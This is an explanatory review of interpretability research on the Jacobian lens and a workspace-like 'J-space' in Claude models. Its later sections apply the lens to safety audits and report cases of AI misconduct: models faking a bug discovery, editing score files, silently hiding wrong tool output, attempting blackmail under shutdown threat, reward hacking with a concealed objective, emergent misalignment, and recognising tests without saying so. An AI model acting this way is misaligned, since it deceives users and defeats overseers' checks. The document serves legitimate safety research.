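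change in scores at position t′ ≈ W_U · (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The matrix in brackets is called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and how the model happens to use it in that prompt. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over source positions, over the same and all later output positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

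J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

In an invented example, a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of 100 contexts. In one of them, a question about legs, the push also raises the score of "8" by 3. The Jacobian for that context alone would associate the direction mainly with "8". Averaged over all 100 contexts, "spider" gains 0.5 and "8" gains only 0.03.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts this average in place of all the layers after ℓ:

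lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of W_U · J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, and a token ranks highly if the activation points strongly along its vector.

In one test, Claude had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the top result was "edly", the next token of the sentence.

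### Comparison with the logit lens

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation directly by W_U. This is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, and it assumes a direction means the same thing in every layer. The assumption works well near the end of the network and poorly before that. Another tool, the tuned lens, learns the map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output.

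Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced meaningless fragments in the lower half of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network and mostly missed the intermediate step. The J-lens revealed intermediate steps most reliably on all six sets of prompts where those steps were known, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Erasing the J-lens directions also disturbed the model's answers to multi-step questions about twice as much as erasing those of either other lens.

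Nanda (2026) explains in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that a learned map picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens, since versions restricted to one position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

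### The J-space

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream, and a weighted sum of enough of them could reproduce any activation. To define a narrower set of activations, Gurnee and colleagues limit the sum to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can produce. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component from the activation.

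In a stream with only two dimensions and three tokens, the J-lens vectors might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If a sum may use only one vector, the J-space consists of three rays. The activation (3, 1) then has the J-space component (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 1). If a sum may use two vectors, the same activation lies entirely within the J-space. The limit on the number of vectors therefore affects what counts as part of the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their choice of limit as somewhat arbitrary.

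The J-lens also has vectors only for concepts that a single token can express. When a question depended on the unstated concept of photosynthesis, the lens could show only the fragment "phot". To partly fix this, the researchers built "template" vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging Claude's activations just before it would say each one. These vectors handled long words much better, but they sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does. The J-space is probably best understood as an approximation of the format the model actually uses.

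### Early, workspace and output layers

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100. When they compared how the J-lens vectors were arranged in each pair of layers, the layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final block. Four other measures changed at about the same depths as the boundaries between these blocks.

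| Measure | Early layers | Workspace layers (about 38 to 92) | Output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the predicted next token | almost never | sometimes, rising slowly | much more often |
| How far a few words stand out from the rest (kurtosis) | hardly at all | clearly | less clearly |
| How much the top word persists across nearby tokens | about as much as chance | most | closer to chance |
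| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors cover | small | large | slightly larger |

In the middle block, the J-lens finds specific words that persist as the text continues, but in the last few layers it mostly finds the next token.

All of these measures rely on the J-lens, which might simply fail to read early layers because they are so far from the output. The researchers therefore devised a test that does not use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of two countries' input vectors:

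(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

They then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A. In early layers, it moved smoothly along the line as α increased. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near one end until α reached a certain value, then switched abruptly to the other.

This is good evidence that the model's processing changes around this depth. It doesn't show that early layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Most of the sharpening took place between layers 21 and 42, so describing the boundary with a single layer number makes it look more abrupt than it is. Gurnee and colleagues add that sampling only some layers exaggerates how distinct the blocks look, and that the transition is more gradual in some models.

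Different workspace layers do different things. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71, the next result, 42, about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only near the end. The researchers checked this order without the J-lens, using vectors made by averaging activations for different values of each result. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing the 42 altered it only around layer 79.

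### How much the J-space holds

To estimate capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together they explained more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions, but the difference never exceeded 10 per cent. Most of what the residual stream carries is therefore outside the J-space.

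The J-space seems to have room for a few topics, each of which activates many related words, so 25 active vectors do not mean 25 separate ideas. After the model read the single word "shark", its top J-lens words included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". The researchers then had it read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared near the top of the ranking in at least one workspace layer, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared near the top after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once.

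Gurnee and colleagues also sorted SAE features by how strongly each pointed towards a few J-lens vectors. At most about 15 per cent of the features, excluding those that mainly produce the next token, qualified as part of the J-space. Many of the others tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Amplification by later layers

If the J-space is a format that many parts of the network share, later components should be unusually sensitive to it. The researchers tested this on the feedforward blocks, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). For a direction v of length 1, they calculated

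gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(random direction)‖

where MLP(v) is the output of the next layer's block when its only input is v. J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in the early layers, which rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the output. The directions that individual neurons write to the stream had a gain of about 1 throughout.

Many neurons contribute to this sensitivity. The researchers divided SAE features into six equal groups by how closely they align with the J-space, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42 per cent of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6 per cent. Some attention heads also specialise in relaying J-space content between token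 positions.

The gain test leaves out everything else that would normally be in the stream, so it only approximates how the blocks behave in use. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness and welfare, raise a more basic objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited and published. They note that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later output. Such directions would probably have large effects inside the network too, even if each one worked through a different mechanism. The amplification is therefore better evidence that J-space directions are influential than that they belong to a single system.

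### Swapping one concept for another

The causal tests exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation alone. If V contains the J-lens vectors for two concepts and c is the activation's pair of coordinates along them, the new activation is

h_new = h + V · (swapped c − c)

For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap while Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Its answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

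The vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping answers. This suggests the model works out the animal first, then uses it to find the number.

To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, the researchers represented concepts without using the J-lens. For the report test, they used Claude's average activation when asked about the concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then made the swap using one part at a time. In the report test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The swap succeeded if the new item moved into Claude's top five answers. In the reasoning test,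 it succeeded if the answer changed to match the new intermediate concept.

| What they swapped | Report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variance in the report test and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test. In the report test, the researchers rescaled the J-space component and the remainder to the same size, so the remainder did not fail because it was too weak.

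The contrast in the report test comes partly from the method, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that affect the model's output. The reasoning test is more informative because the intermediate concept does not appear in the output. The remainder had a real effect in that test, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

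A shared format should also let many different processes use the same concept. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude's answers changed to match China each time. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers, so the evidence for a shared format is much stronger for some kinds of concept than for others. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words may not match the representation it uses.

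### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The same swap did not affect some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. These results held for most of the eight passages tested.

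An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can break lines at a consistent width without any numbers appearing among the top J-lens words. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke the lines. The same information can evidently exist in two forms, and Claude uses only one of them to answer questions.

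In a broader test, the researchers erased the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They left out tokens the model was already likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. Even with the widest range of layers, the model performed close to normal at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

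The damaged model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic. It lost track of facts it would normally infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper.

These results alone do not show a double dissociation, because the researchers report no second set of directions whose removal damages the simpler tasks and spares the harder ones. The Spanish passages are better evidence of selectivity, because a single swap there changed some uses of a fact and left others intact.

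### A format and a band of layers

The J-space is not a structural module, because its directions run through the same residual stream as everything else and no group of neurons is reserved for it. A clustering algorithm applied to a graph of neurons would therefore be unlikely to find it. The J-space is more like the separable directions that Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks, although those directions, unlike the J-space, formed ordinary subspaces.

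The J-space partly meets the test for a functional module, since some kinds of task depend on it much more than others. But those tasks include arithmetic, geography and poetry, which suggests that it supports many abilities rather than one. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning were mostly in the middle and late layers of other models. Those neurons might communicate through a format similar to the J-space, but neither study tested this.

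Global workspace theory also requires specialised modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with specific functions. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

Butlin and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified system, with shared rules for what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the system also coordinates a set of modules, as in the theory. They do not object to the word "workspace", but point out that a network could have many overlapping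 circuits of different sizes instead of the modules the theory describes.

The J-space appears to be emergent. Nothing in the transformer architecture reserves directions for it, and the researchers found it in a Claude model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They have not examined earlier checkpoints, so they don't know when it forms or whether it forms suddenly.

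### A partial replication on Qwen

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote his review at Anthropic's request. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using a J-lens averaged over 25 prompts.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | weak effect in the expected direction |
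| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Bands of layers | present but less distinct |
| Intermediate steps in translation tasks | replicated |
| Intermediate steps in two-step factual questions | swaps worked, but swapping the answer directly worked better |
| Planning rhymes; intermediate steps in arithmetic | did not replicate |

The workspace layers in Qwen looked more like two or three overlapping bands than one, so the figures of 38 and 92 per cent may not apply to other models.

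The result for factual questions matters more because it allows a simpler explanation. The model might represent "France" and "Paris" as a general representation of Frenchness plus a direction for "country" or "capital". Swapping France for China would then change the answer without any two-step reasoning. Nanda thinks the difference in timing largely rules this out for Claude, but the Qwen data did not show this difference. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities might explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

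He still finds the central claim convincing that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the J-lens can partly read. He is less sure of the detailed claims about the memory's structure, some of which may have other explanations or not hold in other models. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and he expects these errors to cause more trouble in interventions than in reading.

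His group also made a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens ranked highly on ambiguous sentences, and when the researchers pushed activations away from them, the model became less likely to recognise a pun or a poem. This preliminary result suggests that a model's working memory includes information about the kind of processing it is about to do, as well as facts about the text.

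### Objections from workspace theorists

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the J-space as a close parallel to the brain's workspace. Their commentary also lists several differences, and Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments in response to some of them.

In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly. A faint image either triggers widespread activity, a process called ignition, or fades away. An early draft of the paper showed nothing comparable. In the later experiment with blended countries, the J-space component had usually settled on one country about halfway through the network, while the remainder often had not. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition in the J-space, but they still say that ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

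They also thought that 25 items was too many, since human working memory holds three or four. The word-list experiments brought the estimate closer to the human figure. In another test, Claude had to copy a sentence while holding a concept in mind and solving a sum. The concept and the sum's answer rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top five J-lens words in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the sum was the only extra task. When Claude held two concepts in mind without solving a sum, the concepts did not interfere with each other. The J-space therefore has limits, but they may differ from those of the human workspace.

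The largest difference is that the brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can replace a few cycles of a loop, and that the model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. This is plausible for short calculations such as the three-step sum. In longer ones, the model has to use attention to retrieve from earlier positions any information it hasn't written down, which is different from keeping it active through loops.

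### Whether "workspace" is the right word

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that hints of AI consciousness help a company attract talented staff and attached customers, even if the people making the claims are sincere. This incentive may be a reason to examine the claims carefully, but it is not evidence against any of the measurements.

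His scientific objections are more relevant. According to a summary in *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he considers the J-space unfalsifiable and trivial as a theory of consciousness, and thinks it waters down the definition. He had already argued in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that a scientific theory of consciousness must be falsifiable and non-trivial, and that many current theories are not. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective replied that his argument would also rule out the statement that water is H2O, since no experiment could separate the two if they are the same thing. Yet that statement could still be falsified, the reader argued, for example if H2O turned out not to behave like water.

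The structural claim doesn't depend on who is right about this, because experiments could have contradicted it. The part of a concept outside the J-space might have changed Claude's reasoning as often as the J-space component did, or the Spanish passage might have continued in French after the swap. The complaint about definitions is stronger, because without evidence of separate modules, "workspace" describes less in Claude than in the theory of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the full architecture described in that theory.

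## Using large-scale structure to find safety-relevant components

Suppose developers want to find the parts of a language model that make it deceive users. Examining every neuron and attention head would take too long, so a top-down search starts with the behaviour and rules out most of the network early. It has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, such as how often the model hides a failure.
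2. Locate the behaviour coarsely, for example in a band of layers, a functional module or the J-space.
3. Rank the components in that region by how much they seem to contribute.
4. Inspect the few at the top to find out what they respond to and what they affect.
5. Change their activity and compare the result with the effect of changing random components.

The search saves time because only a few components need close human attention. Inspecting them also guards against the error in Olah's dog-head example of mistaking the parts that accompany a feature for the feature itself. But if the second step picks the wrong region, the later steps cannot correct the mistake, because components outside that region are never ranked.

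### From the J-space to 1 per cent of attention heads

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a search that starts from a large structure, the J-space in the workspace layers, and narrows to individual components. The behaviour studied was Claude's ability to report a concept that researchers had injected into its activations. They told the model that they might have planted a thought, added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while it read the user's message, and asked what it noticed.

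Gurnee and colleagues then ranked the attention heads in those layers. For each head, they took the matrix that determines what it writes at one token position after reading another, and calculated two scores:

- Gain is how strongly the head amplifies J-lens vectors compared with random directions.
- Label preservation is how well the head keeps the vectors distinct. If its output for "spider" resembles the "spider" vector more than any other, it scores 1. If two other vectors are a better match, it scores 1/3. The researchers compared the average with the head's score on random directions, so a head that copies everything gets no credit.

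They ranked the heads on each score, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1 per cent, which they call broadcast heads. When they repeated the selection for other sets of directions, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors, no equally distinctive group appeared. Finally, they set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero and, for comparison, did the same to random heads from the same layers.

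| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of reporting the injected concept (normally 0.54) | 0.09 | slightly above normal |
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The model could still predict text almost normally, so the damage was fairly specific. The researchers also chose the heads from the weights alone, so they could not have fitted the choice to the behaviour.

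The size of the drop is less surprising because the injected concepts were J-lens vectors, and the researchers had selected the heads for relaying exactly those vectors. The effect was smaller in a less direct test. Removing Claude's J-space content makes it use less sensory and emotional language about its own experience, and removing the broadcast heads produced about a third of that reduction. Random heads are also a lenient control, and heads that strongly relay some other kind of information would be a stricter one. The ranking describes what the broadcast heads have in common but not when each one acts, so the fourth step of the search remains largely undone.

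### J-lens audits of Claude

Developers can also stop at the coarse level and read the J-space directly. Gurnee and colleagues did this with transcripts from safety tests of Claude models, looking for assessments that did not appear in the text.

| Model | What happened | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | It received fabricated search results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
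| Opus 4.6 | It failed to find a software bug, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 | It edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 | It replaced a tool's wrong output without telling the user | "hiding", "secret" |

In the invented bug case, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, before it had written anything about faking. For the search results case, Nanda writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he would not have guessed from the transcript that the model suspected a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it.

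These are selected examples, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. A word in the J-lens doesn't necessarily describe an intention. In the last case, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned its wrong answer, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private.

The researchers also used a well-known blackmail test, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive has a damaging secret and plans to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space early in the scenario. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed the J-space content that represented recognition of a test, it did so in 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent. The share of trials in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

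In most of the altered trials Claude still refused, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on noticing the test. Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates an internal belief. Suppressing these directions may just make the model less likely to write certain words, and a model that has not written "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

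Later research on whether models recognise tests without saying so is less encouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's own statements are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5 against 12.5 per cent), but was less likely to mention being tested when unprompted (2.3 against 11.0 per cent).

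Donnelly and colleagues checked whether methods that read activations can detect when a model has recognised a test. To label these cases, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised one, while keeping any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random response with the sign higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The J-lens had a median AUC of 0.531, and its best variant reached 0.717. Linear probes and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) were not reliable either.

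This is compatible with the blackmail result, because the trained model mostly reacted to exam-like questions. With a system prompt identifying it as one of the models that use the sign, it produced the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on 5.0 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench. Recognising an exam question may leave different traces from suspecting that a scenario is staged. But an auditor who finds no test-related words in the J-lens still has little reason to conclude that the model believes the situation is real.

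Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four stages of its development on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens at the start of each answer.

| Stage | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| before any exposure to cheating | almost none |
| after reading invented documents about ways to cheat | many |
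| after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning | more |
| after safety training, which corrected its behaviour in chat but not in agentic coding | fewer, but still present |

The signal persisted when safety training had only partly worked, as a developer would want from a warning. But it was already strong after training on the documents alone, before the model had practiced cheating, so the lens may respond to what a model has read about cheating as well as to a disposition to cheat. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this case because he suspects that broad misalignment of this kind is easy to detect by other means.

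### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

If developers have a copy of the model from before a problem appeared, they can narrow the search by looking for what changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this approach to study how training GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice about a subject such as car maintenance, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

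They started with a single layer in the middle of the network, where they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal the problem, and kept the roughly 1,000 features whose average activation rose most in the fine-tuned model. Next, they added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and measured how malicious its answers became, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

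The most powerful feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the characters likely to give such answers. These characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the bad behavior spread.

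The search depended on keeping many candidate features until the causal test. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increased activation, and the other nine finalists ranged from 31st to 573rd. If the researchers had tested only the top 100, they would have missed six of the ten.

The toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the others in every case the researchers examined. It also gave early warning of misalignment when they mixed good and bad training examples. With 5 per cent bad data, its activation rose substantially while measured misalignment was still zero. Misaligned answers did not appear until 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad.

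A feature's activation can rise just because fine-tuning focused on one subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore also compares against a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose a car-repair feature rises by 4 after training on either good or bad car advice, while a persona feature rises by 3 after bad advice and by 0.5 after good advice. Comparing either fine-tuned model only with the original would rank the car-repair feature higher. Subtracting the increases from good advice leaves 0 for the car-repair feature and 2.5 for the persona feature.

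*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the character-based explanation. It extracts a group of persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, then compares the effects of intervening on them with the effects of intervening on matched random directions. Extracting the directions before fine-tuning gives better evidence that the persona already existed than finding it in an already misaligned model.

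Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it with a few prompts and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. In one variant, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But the causal test requires a behaviour to measure, and they don't know how it would work for a problem that nobody has identified.

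### Blind audits for a hidden objective

A blind audit deliberately withholds that knowledge from the auditors. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, have particular biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Teams that did not know this objective then tried to discover it. Some could only question the model, while others could also examine its internals. The auditors therefore had to find the behaviour before they could search for its components.

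Nanda describes this as a difficult task that took many researchers a while. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the workspace layers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in the misaligned model when they used the logit lens instead.

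Gurnee and colleagues already knew the answer and counted two words that matched it, so the large apparent saving of effort may be overstated. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to notice the two relevant words and work out what they meant. Nanda considers the result significant evidence that the lens can suggest hypotheses. He also warns that narrow fine-tuning can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make a planted objective easier to find than one that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise notes that it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

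More recent audits use AI agents as the investigators, which makes it possible to compare tools on many models. The gains from looking inside the model have been small or inconsistent:

- *AuditBench* (2026) tested five tools that use a model's internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models, which had learned their hidden behaviours from synthetic documents. They made little difference on another group, and the best tools that only questioned the model did better.
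- *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the benefit depended on what researchers had planted. All three internal tools helped an agent find racial biases. For age biases, one of them, which steers the model's activations, reduced the agent's score by 0.21.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles do not clearly help auditing agents.

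Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an auditing agent. In Nanda's reading, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings but much worse at finding reward hacking and unexpected language switches. He suggests that a single word such as "reward" may be too ambiguous to identify reward hacking.

None of these comparisons tests a map of modules. An agent that can request a list of features still has to decide which layers and components to examine, and the difficulty of that choice may partly explain the low scores.

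### Whether safety behaviour is localised

A top-down search can trace a behaviour to a few components only if the behaviour depends on just a few. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether refusal of harmful requests and related behaviours meet this condition.

The strongest evidence for localisation comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Removing the weights that mattered most for harmful answers sharply reduced such answers, and the same weights contributed to several types of harm. Removing an equal number of random weights of matching sizes had almost no effect.

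The effects of a training method can also depend on a small set of directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. This made the model more honest in tasks that nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it admitted to fabricating a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model did not change its score. On a second test with deceptive instructions, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

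Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion about five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated how safety training had changed each model's weights and took the largest directions of change as a candidate "safety subspace". They then trained the models further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change within that subspace.

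The subspace made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. A subspace specific to safety should have mattered mainly for harmful training. In another test, the researchers trained on mathematics mixed with 20 per cent harmful examples and removed the part of the change that lay in the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations.

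The two results are compatible. Safety training may act through directions important for learning in general, while a much smaller set of weights has a large effect on harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear subspaces, so they did not rule out that a scattered set of individual weights has this effect.

Refusal seems to have several parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Using SAEs, it also found that the categories share a core of features and that each has some features of its own. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that attention components made the largest individual contributions to a refusal direction in all four models, while feedforward blocks made smaller contributions across many layers.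 A search that keeps only the top few components would find the attention components but could miss the feedforward blocks' combined contribution.

The choice of method also affects which neurons a search finds. *NeST* (2026) repeated its search for safety neurons with different random seeds and found an average overlap of 76.8 per cent. With different sets of harmful prompts, the overlap exceeded 90 per cent for most models. But *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two ways of selecting the most relevant 1 per cent of neurons and found an overlap of only 3 to 6 per cent, against about 0.5 per cent by chance. Researchers could use either set to make a model refuse. So a method can give consistent results and still find only one of several sets that would work.

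The selected neurons may not be specific to safety either. *Tripwire* (2026) criticises earlier searches for not controlling how many neurons they select by mistake, and for not separating safety neurons from those that matter for almost everything.

Redundancy is less of a problem for monitoring a harmful ability than for removing it, because monitoring may need only one reliable group of neurons, while removal requires finding every group that can produce the ability.

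### Finding many components and missing a few

A map can make a search much faster and still miss something important. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000,000 neurons contribute to a dangerous behaviour, and a map flags 1,000 neurons, including 40 of the 50. Checking only the flagged neurons makes the search 1,000 times smaller but misses 10 neurons that contribute to the behaviour.

| Neurons | Number | Relevant | Share relevant |
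|---|---|---|---|
| whole model | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| not flagged | 999,000 | 10 | 0.001% |

The map flags 1,000 neurons, of which 40 are relevant and 960 are false leads. A researcher who examines the flagged neurons still finds relevant ones 800 times as often as one who chooses at random, which makes an otherwise impractical search feasible. But the map misses ten relevant neurons. If those ten form a backup pathway, the model may keep the behaviour after developers disable the other 40.

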